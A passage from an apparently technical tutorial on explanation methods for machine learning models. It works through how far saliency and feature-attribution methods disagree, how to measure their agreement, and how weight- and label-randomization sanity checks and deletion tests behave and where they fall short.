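Suppose one map orders five features a, b, c, d, e and another orders them a, c, d, b, e. The top three are a, b, c in the first map and a, c, d in the second. They share two of three features, a and c, so feature agreement is 2/3. Among the top three, only a has the same rank in both maps, so rank agreement is 1/3. The rank differences for the five features are 0, 2, 1, 1 and 0, and their squares add up to 6, so the rank correlation is 1 − 36/120 = 0.7. Of the ten pairs, only b–c and b–d change order, so pairwise rank agreement is 0.8. For the two measures that use signs, suppose a is positive in both maps and c is positive in one and negative in the other.

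| Measure | Value in the example | Average for two random maps |
|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement, top 3 | 0.67 | 0.6 |
| Rank agreement, top 3 | 0.33 | 0.2 |
| Sign agreement, top 3 | 0.33 | 0.3 |
| Signed rank agreement, top 3 | 0.33 | 0.1 |
| Rank correlation | 0.7 | 0 |
| Pairwise rank agreement | 0.8 | 0.5 |

The last column greatly changes how the scores should be interpreted. A feature agreement of 0.67 is only slightly above the 0.6 that two maps would average if they ordered the five features at random. For the top $k$ of $n$ features, random maps average $k/n$ for feature agreement and $1/n$ for rank agreement. One of the main tests by Krishna and colleagues used the top 5 of 7 features. Two sets of 5 out of 7 must share at least 3, so feature agreement can't fall below 0.6, and random maps average 0.71. Krishna and colleagues treat anything under 0.75 as a non-trivial disagreement,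 a threshold barely above that average.

Rank agreement has the opposite problem, as it can be too strict. If the second map ranks e first and keeps the others in order, giving e, a, b, c, d, every feature changes rank. Rank agreement for the top four is then 0, although the two maps share three of the four. Krishna and colleagues also tried a softer version that gives a shared feature partial credit when its ranks are close. This raises the score in the first example from 0.33 to 0.56, and it also showed milder disagreement on their data.

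### Six methods on four datasets

The six methods were the plain gradient, SmoothGrad, Input times Gradient, Integrated Gradients, LIME and KernelSHAP. KernelSHAP estimates Shapley values by switching features off in many combinations and fitting a weighted linear model to the outputs, so it is closely related to LIME.

Two of the datasets were tables. COMPAS has seven features for each of 4,937 criminal defendants, and the models predicted whether a commercial risk tool would rate a defendant as high or low risk. German Credit has twenty features for each of 1,000 loan applicants. The third dataset, AG News, contains sentences from news articles, which an LSTM sorted into four topics. For images, Krishna and colleagues used a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet and explained its predictions for 1,449 photographs from PASCAL VOC 2012, which includes outlines of the objects.

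Small sample sizes can't explain much of the disagreement they found. For tabular data, they used 2,000 samples for every method that needs a sample size. They averaged SmoothGrad over 500 noisy copies for text and 200 for images, and ran Integrated Gradients with 500 steps for text and 400 for images.

On the tabular data, the plain gradient and SmoothGrad agreed strongly, as did Input times Gradient and Integrated Gradients. Pairs that mixed the two groups agreed less. The rank correlation also varied a lot between defendants. For the COMPAS neural network, 14 of the 15 pairs of methods had a negative rank correlation on more than one defendant, meaning one method's order was closer to the reverse of the other's.

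Disagreement was stronger for text. Among each method's top 11 words, about a quarter of an average sentence, most pairs of methods had a rank agreement below 0.1, though two random maps would average only about 0.02. Some pairs still shared many top words. The plain gradient and Input times Gradient, for example, had a feature agreement of 0.61, compared with about 0.25 by chance, even though they disagreed on the tabular data. LIME's average rank correlation with the other methods was 0.273, and KernelSHAP's was 0.113.

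Krishna and colleagues' image results look contradictory. They compared the gradient methods pixel by pixel and found a rank correlation of 0.001 between Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad. The other gradient pairs disagreed about as strongly. But they compared LIME and KernelSHAP on whole regions defined by object outlines, and found a rank correlation of 0.898 and a feature agreement of 0.954.

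### How much comes from multiplying by the input

The split on the tables matches the difference between sensitivity, which the plain gradient and SmoothGrad measure, and contribution, which Input times Gradient and Integrated Gradients aim to measure.

Logistic regression, one of the models in the study, computes a weighted sum, as the investment forecast does, so the two groups of methods can disagree without either being wrong. The plain gradient and SmoothGrad rank features by their weights $w_i$, while Input times Gradient, and Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zero, rank them by $w_i x_i$. Explaining the probability instead of the score doesn't change these rankings, because it rescales every feature's attribution by the same factor. If the model takes the raw number of prior crimes as a feature and that feature has the largest weight, then for a defendant with no prior crimes,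 the first two methods rank it first and the other two rank it last.

Krishna and colleagues found the same grouping across their models, so at least part of the disagreement on the neural networks must have the same harmless source. They don't report how large that part is.

This is why Sarpong and Commey argue that a disagreement is informative only if the methods share choices such as the baseline and how they perturb the input. They note that it would be strange if the plain gradient and KernelSHAP agreed. *GRANITE* (2026), which looks for regions of the data where explanations agree, also narrows the definition of disagreement. It fixes what the explanations measure and counts only disagreements that come from how they treat missing features or interactions between features.

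Multiplication can do even more damage on images. With the usual ImageNet normalisation, a pixel darker than average has a negative value, and multiplying by it reverses the sign of the gradient. Take four pixels:

| Pixel | Gradient | Input | Gradient × input |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.4 | −1 | −0.4 |
| B | 0.3 | 1 | 0.3 |
| C | −0.2 | −1 | 0.2 |
| D | −0.1 | 1 | −0.1 |

Both maps rank the pixels A, B, C, D by magnitude, so their rank correlation is 1. By signed score, the gradient ranks them A, B, D, C and the product ranks them B, C, D, A, so the correlation is −0.4. Krishna and colleagues' formula for rank correlation doesn't specify whether to rank by magnitude or by signed score. If they ranked signed scores, sign reversals alone could push the correlation between Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad close to zero. But sign reversals wouldn't explain why the plain gradient and SmoothGrad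 also disagreed on pixels, since neither multiplies by the input.

### What ranking every pixel does

A photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 50,176 pixels to rank, and most of them may hardly matter to the prediction. Rank correlation gives the order of these unimportant pixels as much weight as the order of the important ones. Suppose two maps agree perfectly on which pixels make up the top share $q$ and on their order, and order all the others at random. With many pixels, the rank correlation is then about

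$$\rho = 1 - (1-q)^3$$

For $q$ = 0.01, this is 0.03. So two maps can agree on each of the 500 highest-scoring pixels, the ones a reader sees in the heatmap, and still have a rank correlation near zero. The figure of 0.001 is even lower, which suggests that Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad had less in common than two such maps would, or that opposite signs cancelled out some of the agreement.

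Working with regions removes much of this randomness. The Spearman-Brown formula from the previous section roughly estimates the effect of summing the scores in each region, assuming that two maps share a signal that covers the whole region and otherwise differ independently from pixel to pixel. For a region of 10,000 pixels, about a fifth of the photograph, a pixel-level correlation of 0.001 becomes 0.91. Real maps won't meet these assumptions exactly, and a correlation of 0.001 is so close to zero that there may be no shared signal to recover. But the calculation shows that 0.001 on pixels and 0.898 on regions needn't conflict.

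Krishna and colleagues suggest that the level of detail may explain the gap, but their experiment can't confirm this because they changed both the methods and the features. The gap could also arise because LIME and KernelSHAP are similar algorithms, or because the object outlines divide most photographs into only a few regions, which two methods can easily rank in the same order. Summing the gradient scores within the same regions and recomputing the correlation would separate these explanations without running the network again.

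### How much comes from the model

On both tabular datasets, the methods disagreed at least about as much on the neural network as on logistic regression. Krishna and colleagues suggest that complex models are harder to approximate, so different methods get them wrong in different ways. The network's extra complexity didn't improve its accuracy, which was 73 percent on COMPAS, compared with 75 percent for logistic regression, and 64 percent on German Credit, compared with 65 percent.

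Krishna and colleagues also suggest that more features lead to more disagreement, because German Credit had lower rank agreement than COMPAS. Chance accounts for some of that, since the average rank agreement of random maps falls from 1/7 on COMPAS to 1/20 on German Credit. When they added two tables with more features, up to 128, they saw no drastic change in rank correlation or pairwise rank agreement, whose chance levels don't fall as features are added. However, LIME and KernelSHAP correlated much less with the other methods on the largest table.

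Experiments on text give better evidence that the model matters. *Order in the Court* (Neely, Schouten and colleagues, 2021) compared LIME, Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT, GradientSHAP and DeepLIFT SHAP on five language datasets, with 500 test examples from each. It applied them to a BiLSTM, which reads the text in both directions, and to DistilBERT, a compact transformer. It measured agreement with Kendall's tau, the share of feature pairs that two methods rank in the same order minus the share they rank in the opposite order. For the five-feature example, tau is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6.

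The average tau between methods was 0.43 on the BiLSTM and 0.11 on DistilBERT. Without ties, this means that two methods put 71 percent of word pairs in the same order on the BiLSTM but only 55 percent on DistilBERT, where tossing a coin would give 50. These averages leave out pairs such as Integrated Gradients and GradientSHAP, which are similar by design. The results for SST-2, a set of film review sentences, show how far a single pair can fall:

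| Pair of methods | Tau on the BiLSTM | Tau on DistilBERT |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients and GradientSHAP | 0.97 | 0.50 |
| Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT | 0.87 | 0.05 |
| LIME and Integrated Gradients | 0.50 | 0.29 |
| LIME and DeepLIFT | 0.47 | 0.06 |

Multiplying by the input can't explain the drop from 0.87 to 0.05, because Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT both do it. Accuracy can't explain it either, since the BiLSTM scored 83 percent and DistilBERT 84 percent. Some of the drop may come from DeepLIFT, whose Rescale rule works poorly on networks that multiply signals together, as transformers do in every attention layer. But on every dataset, including SST-2, LIME and Integrated Gradients also agreed less for DistilBERT than for the BiLSTM. On IMDb film reviews, their tau fell from 0.65 to 0.11.

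Agreement also depends on the task. When Neely and colleagues included attention weights as another explanation, the average tau on the BiLSTM was 0.42 for single texts and 0.23 for tasks that compare two texts. They point out that comparison tasks may have several equally good rankings of the words. If two words together reveal a contradiction, neither is obviously more important.

Training can also change how much the methods agree. In *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem*, Schwarzschild, Cembalest and colleagues (2023) rewarded a network during training for making the plain gradient and Integrated Gradients agree. On a table of Californian house prices, their pairwise rank agreement, the share of feature pairs that both methods put in the same order, rose from 87 to 96 percent. These two methods were one of the pairs that disagreed more on COMPAS, but here they agreed on 87 percent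 of feature pairs even before this training, so the split between the two groups varies from dataset to dataset. SmoothGrad and LIME agreed on only 56 percent before this training.

More recent work covers a wider range of tasks but has not settled why the methods disagree. *Let's Agree to Disagree* (2024) studies the disagreement in models that summarise text and tries to reduce it by explaining the text in segments. *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* (2024) uses simulated data to check whether methods attribute relevance correctly, and examines misreadings that come from the baseline and from the way people plot the scores.

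### Ranks or raw scores

Part of the low agreement on text may come from converting scores to ranks. *Easy to Decide, Hard to Agree* (2022) points out that tiny differences between scores can reorder many words, and recommends Pearson's correlation, which uses the scores themselves. On the same maps, Pearson's correlation gave higher agreement than Kendall's tau.

For example, suppose one map gives four words scores of 10, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and another gives them 10, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. Both maps assign nearly all the importance to the first word. Their rank correlation is only 0.2, but their Pearson correlation is above 0.999.

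That second number has its own weakness, because it depends almost entirely on one word. In a photograph, a few extreme pixels could produce a high Pearson correlation between two maps that differ everywhere else. The two measures can also conflict in the other direction. Schwarzschild and colleagues show a pair of maps with a Pearson correlation of −0.83 and a rank correlation of 1. They rank by magnitude, so two maps with opposite signs can have the same order.

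Data scientists focus on the top 5 to 10 features, but the simpler fix of ignoring the order of the rest doesn't eliminate the disagreement. *A Song of (Dis)agreement* (2022) discusses the objection that complete rankings of words shouldn't be expected to match, and cites evidence of widespread disagreement among the top features as well, whether their number is fixed or varies with text length.

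### Comparing two maps in practice

A user who wants a meaningful number for a particular model can take the following steps:

1. Explain the same output with both methods, with the same preprocessing and, if both use a baseline, the same baseline.
2. Run each method that uses random numbers twice, with different seeds, and compute its correlation with itself.
3. For images, add up the scores in regions large enough to mean something to the reader, then compute the rank correlation between the regions.
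4. Report the overlap between the top features beside the overlap expected by chance.

The second step is to estimate the highest correlation the two methods could reach. If repeated runs of each method correlate at $r_a$ and $r_b$, random error limits the correlation between the methods to about $\sqrt{r_a r_b}$. For example, if two SmoothGrad runs correlate at only 0.64 and Integrated Gradients gives the same map every time, the limit is 0.8, so a measured correlation of 0.75 would be close to complete agreement.

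Krishna and colleagues avoided comparing maps by their top features when the features were pixels, because a single pixel has little meaning. The overlap between two maps' top $k$ pixels can still be useful if $k$ is large enough. Two random maps of 50,176 pixels would share about 5 of their top 500, so sharing 100 is clear evidence of agreement, even though the other 400 differ.

Averaging any of these measures over a dataset can hide the inputs where the methods disagree. Two methods with an average rank correlation of 0.6 may agree almost perfectly on most inputs and rank features in opposite orders on a few. Checking the lowest-scoring inputs is an easy way to find predictions that need another look.

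### How people chose between conflicting explanations

For the second study, Krishna and colleagues recruited 25 people, 13 from universities and 12 from companies. Twelve of the 25 had also taken part in the interviews, so the two studies aren't independent. Each participant saw five pairs of explanations for predictions by the COMPAS neural network, with the scores of all seven features shown as bars. For each pair, participants said how far the two explanations agreed and, unless the two agreed completely, which one they would rely on.

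In 68 percent of their answers, participants said that the explanations mostly or completely disagreed. This isn't an estimate of how common disagreement is, because Krishna and colleagues selected the cases, and their paper describes the selection inconsistently. The main text says they chose cases with high disagreement, but the appendix says they chose the case with the highest rank correlation for each pair of methods, which would favour agreement. The paper is also inconsistent about the colour of positive bars, which is blue in the main text and red in the instructions to participants.

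The answers are consistent with the measurements. Everyone who saw the plain gradient beside SmoothGrad thought the two maps agreed at least to some extent, and everyone who saw it beside Integrated Gradients thought the two maps disagreed.

When the explanations conflicted, participants chose KernelSHAP in 66.7 percent of the comparisons that included it, but chose Input times Gradient in only 7.0 percent of its comparisons. They answered "it depends" in 38 percent of cases, so an average method would have been chosen about 31 percent of the time. The samples are small, with each method appearing in about 42 of the 125 comparisons if Krishna and colleagues spread the pairs evenly.

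The reasons for choosing a method fell into three main groups:

| Reason | Share |
|---|---|
| The method is better in general, because of its theory, stability or date of publication | 33% |
| The explanation fits the participant's intuition | 32% |
| LIME and SHAP are better for tables | 23% |

The third reason has some merit. Four of the seven COMPAS features are categories, such as sex and whether the charge was a misdemeanour or a felony. Categories can't change by small amounts, so methods that switch features off and on suit them better than gradients do. But participants often gave the type of data as their only reason, and about a quarter of the stated reasons for favouring KernelSHAP were that participants knew it better.

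Theory is also a reasonable basis for choosing a method if it matches the question. One participant trusted the gradient only very close to the input, which correctly reflects its limits. Another preferred Integrated Gradients because it came out later, but that is not evidence that its map is right for this model.

Fit with intuition is the most worrying reason, because people often use explanations to check whether a model is doing something unexpected. One participant noted that Input times Gradient gave weight only to age and race, and thought this might reflect bias in the data. If the model did rely on those features, this explanation would have been the useful one even though it looked wrong.

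### Where the 86 percent comes from

The study's best-known result is that 86 percent of the participants who encountered disagreements resolved them with improvised rules or didn't know how to resolve them. This percentage is based on 14 people, though Krishna and colleagues describe it in their introduction as a share of the participants in the online study. Of the 25 participants, 20 had used explanation methods in their work, 19 of those answered the question about disagreements, and 14 of those said they encountered disagreements.

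Seven of the 14 used personal rules, such as picking a favourite method, the easiest to implement, or the best documented. Five had no clear way to decide, and some of them hoped researchers would provide guidance. Together these groups make up 86 percent of the participants (12 of 14), but even if the 14 were a random sample of practitioners, the 95 percent confidence interval would run from about 60 to 96 percent. The study is good evidence that many experienced users lack a method for resolving disagreements, but it doesn't establish how many.

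Other research also suggests that even people experienced with these tools can misuse them. *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods* (Galinkin, 2022) cites a 2020 study by Kaur and colleagues, *Interpreting Interpretability*, as showing that data scientists tend to misuse explanations from tools like SHAP and rely on them too much. Galinkin adds that people tend to believe a model is correct even when its explanations are wrong or random. Using only a favourite method is therefore risky, because the user won't see conflicting maps from other methods that might have prompted a check.

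The remaining two of the 14 said they would use another measure, such as how faithful each explanation is to the model. This is the most principled answer, but it requires choosing a measure. *The Disagreement Problem in Faithfulness Metrics*, which compares such measures on tabular data, notes that there are so many that users still don't know how to proceed.

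## Testing whether a map depends on the trained model

A user can rule out some saliency methods without knowing what a correct map looks like. A network's weights hold everything it learned in training, so if a map stays the same when random numbers replace the weights, the map can't explain what the network learned. Adebayo and colleagues based two tests on this idea, randomizing the weights in one and the training labels in the other.

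### Randomizing the weights

The weight test works as follows:

1. Make a map for one image and one class with the trained network.
2. Put random values in the top layer, which outputs the class scores, and make a new map for the same image and class.
3. Randomize the next layer down as well, make another map, and continue until every layer is random.
4. Measure how similar each new map is to the original.

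Adebayo and colleagues call this cascading randomization. They also randomized one layer at a time while the others kept their trained weights, to find out which layers a map depends on.

The test covered Inception v3, randomized in 17 steps, and small networks trained on handwritten digits (MNIST) or pictures of clothing (Fashion MNIST). The similarity measures were rank correlation, with and without signs, and two measures of visual likeness. One of these, the structural similarity index (SSIM), compares two images patch by patch. Comparing gradient maps with noise gave values within 0.002 of zero on all four measures, so a value well above zero means that part of the original map survived the randomization.

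The plain gradient and Grad-CAM passed, because their maps changed when the weights were randomized. The maps from Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM barely changed on any network, even when every weight was random. For example, the Guided Backpropagation map for a network trained to estimate children's ages from bone X-rays was virtually indistinguishable from the map for a copy with random weights.

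### Shuffling the training labels

For the other test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a new network of the same design until it got more than 95 percent of the shuffled labels right. The network could only memorize these labels because they had no connection to the images, and it did no better than guessing on new images. The researchers then compared its maps with those of a network trained on the true labels. If the maps were the same, they would explain nothing about how an image relates to its label, such as how a CT scan relates to its diagnosis.

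On digits and clothing, the plain gradient maps changed substantially, and the Grad-CAM maps broke up into more pieces. Guided Backpropagation maps also changed visibly but still gave positive scores to most of the digit, so a casual viewer could have taken them for sensible explanations. The label test needs the training data and a full training run, whereas the weight test needs only a few extra maps.

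### Why the verdict on Integrated Gradients depends on the sign

For Integrated Gradients and Input times Gradient, the measures gave conflicting results. The signed rank correlation fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized. But the outline of a bird was still visible after several more randomization steps, and the rank correlation of the absolute values stayed higher.

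The outline survives because both methods multiply by the input. Gupta and Arora (2019) point out in *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* that multiplying an image by each of two unrelated random vectors gives two pictures that look much alike. Suppose 80 percent of the pixels in an image of a handwritten digit are background with a value of 0, and the gradients before and after randomization are unrelated. Both maps then give every background pixel a score of 0 and every stroke pixel a nonzero score. If pixels are ranked by absolute value, every stroke pixel ranks above every background pixel in both maps, so the rank correlation is 0.98. The correlation falls to about 0 if they are ranked by signed score, because a stroke pixel's score is as likely to be negative as positive.

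The signed result is fairer to these methods because their signs carry meaning, but a heatmap of absolute values shows the version that fails the test.

Captum developers Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021) tested this explanation in *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*. They compared ordinary Integrated Gradients with a version that doesn't multiply the average gradient by the difference between input and baseline. On an Inception network, the version without the multiplier had an SSIM about half as high, and its maps looked random from the third step of randomization onward, while the ordinary maps still showed the image. The researchers advise comparing maps with and without the multiplier, which Captum's `multiply_by_inputs` setting allows. Without the multiplier, however, the scores no longer add up to the change in output, so they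 measure average sensitivity instead of contribution.

Gupta and Arora changed the Input times Gradient method. They compute a map for every class and let the classes compete for each pixel. A pixel keeps a positive score for the explained class only if no other class gives it a higher one, and a negative score only if no other class gives it a lower one. All other pixels get 0. If the gradients are random and there are 1,000 classes, each class keeps its score at well under 1 percent of the pixels, so the map goes almost blank and the method passes the test. But the competition rule guarantees most of that change, so passing adds little evidence that the trained network's map is right.

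### SmoothGrad and VarGrad

SmoothGrad maps built on the plain gradient changed substantially in the label test. According to the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), SmoothGrad also passes the weight test, but its map then looks like the output of a noisy edge detector instead of pure noise. Adebayo and colleagues included VarGrad maps for a digit classifier but didn't say in their written results whether VarGrad passed.

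If a base method gives the same map for the trained and the random network on every noisy copy of the input, then the mean, mean square and variance of those maps are also the same for both networks. No Noise Tunnel setting can therefore make such a method depend on the weights.

SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad also discard the sign. When the base method is Integrated Gradients or Input times Gradient, randomization changes the sign most clearly, while the outline comes from the input. Applying either SmoothGrad-Squared or VarGrad to these methods is therefore likely to preserve the outline and do badly on the randomization test, and a signed correlation can't reveal the sign changes because the sign has been removed.

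### The edge detector, and why a random network draws outlines

An edge detector doesn't use the network, so randomization doesn't change its output, and it would fail both tests. Adebayo and colleagues found that Guided Backpropagation and its variants, whose maps changed least under randomization, also produced the maps most similar to an edge detector's output, as measured by SSIM. When they blacked out everything in an image except its edges, the maps from Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM looked much the same.

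They traced the effect to the network's convolutional design, which slides the same small filter over the whole image. Their simplest example applies one filter, passes the result at each position through a ReLU, and adds up the outputs. A pixel's gradient then depends only on which of the ReLUs around it are active.

A single row of pixels can show this. Part of the row has the values 1, 1, 1, 3, 3, 3, and a random filter multiplies each pixel's left neighbour by 0.5, the pixel itself by −1 and its right neighbour by 0.3.

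- In the dark stretch the filter gives 0.5 − 1 + 0.3 = −0.2, so the ReLU is off.
- In the bright stretch it gives 1.5 − 3 + 0.9 = −0.6, so the ReLU is off there too.
- At the last dark pixel it gives 0.5 − 1 + 0.9 = 0.4, so the ReLU is on.
- At the first bright pixel it gives 0.5 − 3 + 0.9 = −1.6, so the ReLU is off.

Only one ReLU is on, and the gradient is 0.5, −1 and 0.3 for the three pixels around it and 0 everywhere else. The map marks the edge exactly, although the network is untrained. If the signs of the filter are reversed, the gradient is 0.2 in the flat regions and 0.7, −0.8 and 0.5 at the same three pixels, so the edge still stands out.

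Adebayo and colleagues only suggest that something similar happens in a deep network, which is more complicated. But the example explains how even a plain gradient map from an untrained network can show outlines. They acknowledge that such a map may still carry information about the network's architecture.

### Text, object detectors and transformers

The results for images don't carry over to text. Kokhlikyan and colleagues ran the weight test on BERT, a transformer, trained to classify film reviews as positive or negative. Both versions of Integrated Gradients changed as soon as they randomized the first layer, and the typical similarity to the original map was close to zero. They say text differs from images because the vectors that represent words have no visible structure like an outline, and because adding up the scores within each vector lets positive and negative values cancel. Their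 main comparisons used about ten examples for each type of data, so the averages are rough.

Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues (2023), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors*, tested object detectors, which are networks that draw boxes around objects and name them. They compared maps from trained and fully randomized detectors by eye on 15 images, using six criteria, including whether the texture changed and whether the randomized map still looked like an edge detector's output. A score of 7, the maximum, indicates the greatest sensitivity to the weights on their scale.

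| Detector | Guided Backpropagation | The same with SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | The same with SmoothGrad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientDet-D0 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| SSD512 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Faster R-CNN | 1 | 1 | 5 | 5 |

Adding SmoothGrad made no difference to any score. The detector mattered more than the saliency method, and Padmanabhan and colleagues conclude that some models are easier to explain than others. They attribute Guided Backpropagation's top score to the lack of ReLUs in EfficientDet-D0. Guided Backpropagation differs from the plain gradient only at ReLUs, so the two methods are the same on this network.

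The low scores for Faster R-CNN came with a checkerboard pattern that appeared in the maps as the model's weights were randomized. This pattern also raised the SSIM. The paper's discussion says that every method passed, but its captions say that Faster R-CNN failed. No method failed in a label test that used a version of SSD on sonar images of marine debris. For some objects, though, only the strength and texture of the map changed, which is a reason to run the test separately for each class.

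Passing the test shows only that a map depends on the model's weights, but people easily read more into it. In *Disentangling Visual Transformers*, Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie (2025) designed an image transformer that computes its class score by adding up contributions from patches of the image, and these contributions also form its saliency map. Under cascading randomization, the correlation with the original map fell below 0.5 after the first layer and then levelled off. They conclude that the highlighted regions "are indeed what the model sees", which is more than the test can establish. The network's design supports their maps much better than the test result does.

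### When the task hides the difference

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, object that maps for a trained network and a random one may look the same because the task is too simple. In a picture of a handwritten digit, the map for a trained network should highlight the digit, and the map for a random network may highlight it too because nothing else is there. The similarity then doesn't show whether the saliency method depends on the trained model. Many ImageNet photographs have the same problem because they show one large object in the centre. In causal terms, the choice of task is a confounder because it affects both the trained network and the images used to test it.

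They designed tasks where the correct map is known and differs from what a random network would highlight:

- **Half digits.** They erased the bottom half of some digits and trained a network to recognise which ones. On intact digits, its Guided Backpropagation maps differed clearly from a random network's.
- **Digits with shapes.** They added a rectangle, a circle or nothing to each picture. One network learned to name the shape and another to name the digit, each with 99 percent accuracy. The maps highlighted the shape for the first network and the digit for the second.
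- **Pairs of photographs.** They put two ImageNet pictures side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only one of them determined the label. The trained network's maps highlighted the espresso, while a random network's highlighted both pictures.

Guided Backpropagation and the plain gradient both passed on these tasks. Yona and Greenfeld conclude that the tests give no reason to prefer one over the other, and that the condition may be too weak to distinguish between existing methods.

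The experiments refute the idea that Guided Backpropagation is completely independent of the model. But on ordinary photographs, its maps for trained and random networks were nearly identical, which limits its use for debugging an ordinary classifier. The evidence also consists mostly of example maps, without measurements of how often the method succeeds. A user can run a similar test for a specific application by adding an object that is irrelevant to the label and checking whether the map ignores it.

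### Noise can pass, and a good map can stay the same

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks for Evaluations of Deep Neural Network Explanations*, found that the weight test ranks methods very differently from tests that hide the highest-scoring parts of an image. Guided Backpropagation did worse than three gradient methods in the weight test but clearly better when regions were covered with a blurred copy of the image. The same was true of several variants of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which distributes the class score backwards through the network. Five of the six authors helped to invent LRP, so they had an interest in the outcome, but their two main arguments do not depend on trusting them.

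The first concerns the similarity measure. SSIM multiplies two factors. One compares the average scores of two patches $A$ and $B$, and the other compares how the scores vary within them:

$$\frac{2\,\mathrm{cov}(A,B)+c}{\mathrm{var}(A)+\mathrm{var}(B)+c}$$

where $c$ is a small constant. If both maps are independent noise, the covariance is about 0. With variances of 0.04 and a $c$ of 0.0009, this factor is only 0.011, compared with 1 for identical patches. A "saliency method" that ignored the network and returned new random numbers each time would therefore pass with an almost perfect score. Rank correlation has the same weakness. Gradients in deep ReLU networks behave much like noise, so the measures favour the speckled maps of the plain gradient over cleaner ones.

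The other argument is that randomizing from the top down leaves the lower layers intact, and if they don't respond to a patch of grass, the layers above them can't either. A faithful map should then give the grass a low score both before and after randomization. Strong signals from the lower layers also tend to stay strong. Suppose two equally large groups of units are given random weights, and every unit in one group is at least ten times as active as any in the other. If the strong group's total contribution is positive, the chance that the weak group's total exceeds it is about 3 percent at most.

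Some networks also have skip connections, which carry signals past a layer unchanged. When Binder and colleagues randomized one layer of ResNet-34, which has these connections, its class scores and maps stayed similar. Similar maps were the correct result, because the model had barely changed.

These are good reasons not to rank methods by how much their maps change, and Binder and colleagues recommend using the result only as a yes-or-no answer. They agree that changing the model should change the explanation. Their point about intact lower layers doesn't explain the Guided Backpropagation result, because its maps stayed nearly the same even after every layer was randomized.

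### Repairs to the weight test

*A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Hedström, Weber and colleagues, 2024) proposes two new versions of the model parameter randomization test (MPRT). One of them, Smooth MPRT, randomizes layers from the bottom up and, like SmoothGrad, averages each map over 50 noisy copies of the input before comparing it. For both the plain gradient and SmoothGrad, this made the maps from before and after randomization more similar, as one would expect if noise had been helping these methods in the original test. But the largest gap in SSIM between methods shrank only from 0.38 to 0.34 on one network and from 0.50 to 0.46 on another. By this measure, noise explains a small part of the differences between methods.

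Efficient MPRT drops the comparison between maps. It sorts the scores of a map into $B$ bins, computes the entropy $\xi$ from the share $p_b$ in each bin, and measures how much the entropy $\hat{\xi}$ of the fully random network's map exceeds it:

$$\xi = -\sum_{b=1}^{B} p_b \log p_b, \qquad \text{score} = \frac{\hat{\xi}-\xi}{\xi}$$

If 90 percent of the trained network's scores fall in one bin and 10 percent in another, the entropy is 0.325. If the random network's scores split evenly between two bins, it is 0.693, and the relative rise is 1.13. A rise in entropy means the map became less orderly, which Hedström and colleagues expect from a faithful method.

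This avoids rewarding noise in the comparison, but the bins don't record where the pixels are. If randomization moved every bright pixel somewhere else without changing the set of scores, the result would be 0, even though the two maps highlighted different pixels. Using this version alongside a direct comparison is safer than using only one of them.

### Shifting the input by a constant

The randomization tests check that a map changes when the model does. Kindermans and colleagues propose the reverse in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* (2017): if a change makes no difference to the model, the map should stay the same. They add a constant $m$ to every input and adjust the biases in the first layer to cancel it:

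$$b_2 = b_1 - w^T m, \qquad w^T(x+m) + b_2 = w^T x + b_1$$

The first layer now produces exactly the same values as before, so the outputs and the gradients are also the same.

A model that outputs $0.5x$ gives 0.5 at $x = 1$. If 10 is added to the input, a second model with the same weight and a bias of −5 also gives 0.5. The plain gradient is 0.5 for both models. Input times Gradient gives 1 × 0.5 = 0.5 for the first and 11 × 0.5 = 5.5 for the second. Integrated Gradients gives the same two values with a baseline of zero, but if the baseline moves to 10 along with the data, the attribution stays at 0.5.

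Input times Gradient can produce very different maps for two models with identical predictions, depending on where the average colour is subtracted from the image. If the software subtracts it before the image reaches the model, the method multiplies the gradient by the difference from the average. If the model's first layer subtracts it, the method multiplies the gradient by the original pixel value. A user comparing two implementations should therefore check where the subtraction takes place.

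Whether failing the shift test is a fault depends on what zero means. If zero means no money invested, the baseline should shift with the scale so that it still means that. The test is most useful for exposing a baseline that someone chose only because it was zero. It can't replace the randomization tests, since Guided Backpropagation passes it simply because the shift leaves every ReLU and every signal in the backward pass unchanged.

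### Running the weight test and reading a pass

The criticisms suggest a version that a user can run on a particular model:

1. Make maps for a few dozen images with the trained network.
2. Randomize every layer, including biases and normalization settings, and make maps for the same images and classes. Repeat with several random networks. Kokhlikyan and colleagues used ten.
3. Compare the maps by signed and by absolute rank correlation, and look at them as well.
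4. For a method that adds noise, also compare two runs on the trained network with different seeds.

The last step prevents a false pass. If two SmoothGrad runs on the same network correlate at only 0.3, a correlation of 0.25 after randomization is almost no change, and the user needs to average more noisy copies before the test is informative. This step doesn't remove the general advantage of speckled maps, because a plain gradient map is identical on every run, however noisy it looks.

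If a method clearly fails when all the weights are random, that is a good reason not to use it to debug that kind of model. Passing is much weaker evidence in the method's favor. Suppose a method ranked pixels by absolute gradient in reverse, with the smallest gradient first. The rank correlation between its maps before and after randomization would be the same as for the absolute gradient, so it would pass whenever the absolute gradient did. Yet it would highlight the pixels to which the model's score is least sensitive.

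## Testing whether the highlighted pixels matter to the model

In a deletion test, the user sorts the pixels by score, replaces the top ones with a neutral value such as grey, and records how far the class score or the accuracy falls. A steeper fall indicates a better map. A map that ranks pixels in reverse can pass a randomization test, but it should do badly on this one, because deleting its top-scored pixels would barely change the network's output.

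Deletion tests measure contribution, so they are a poor way to judge a map meant to show sensitivity. In the two-feature function at (2, 1), for example, the plain gradient scores worse because it ranks $x_2$ first, but deleting $x_1$ lowers the output more.

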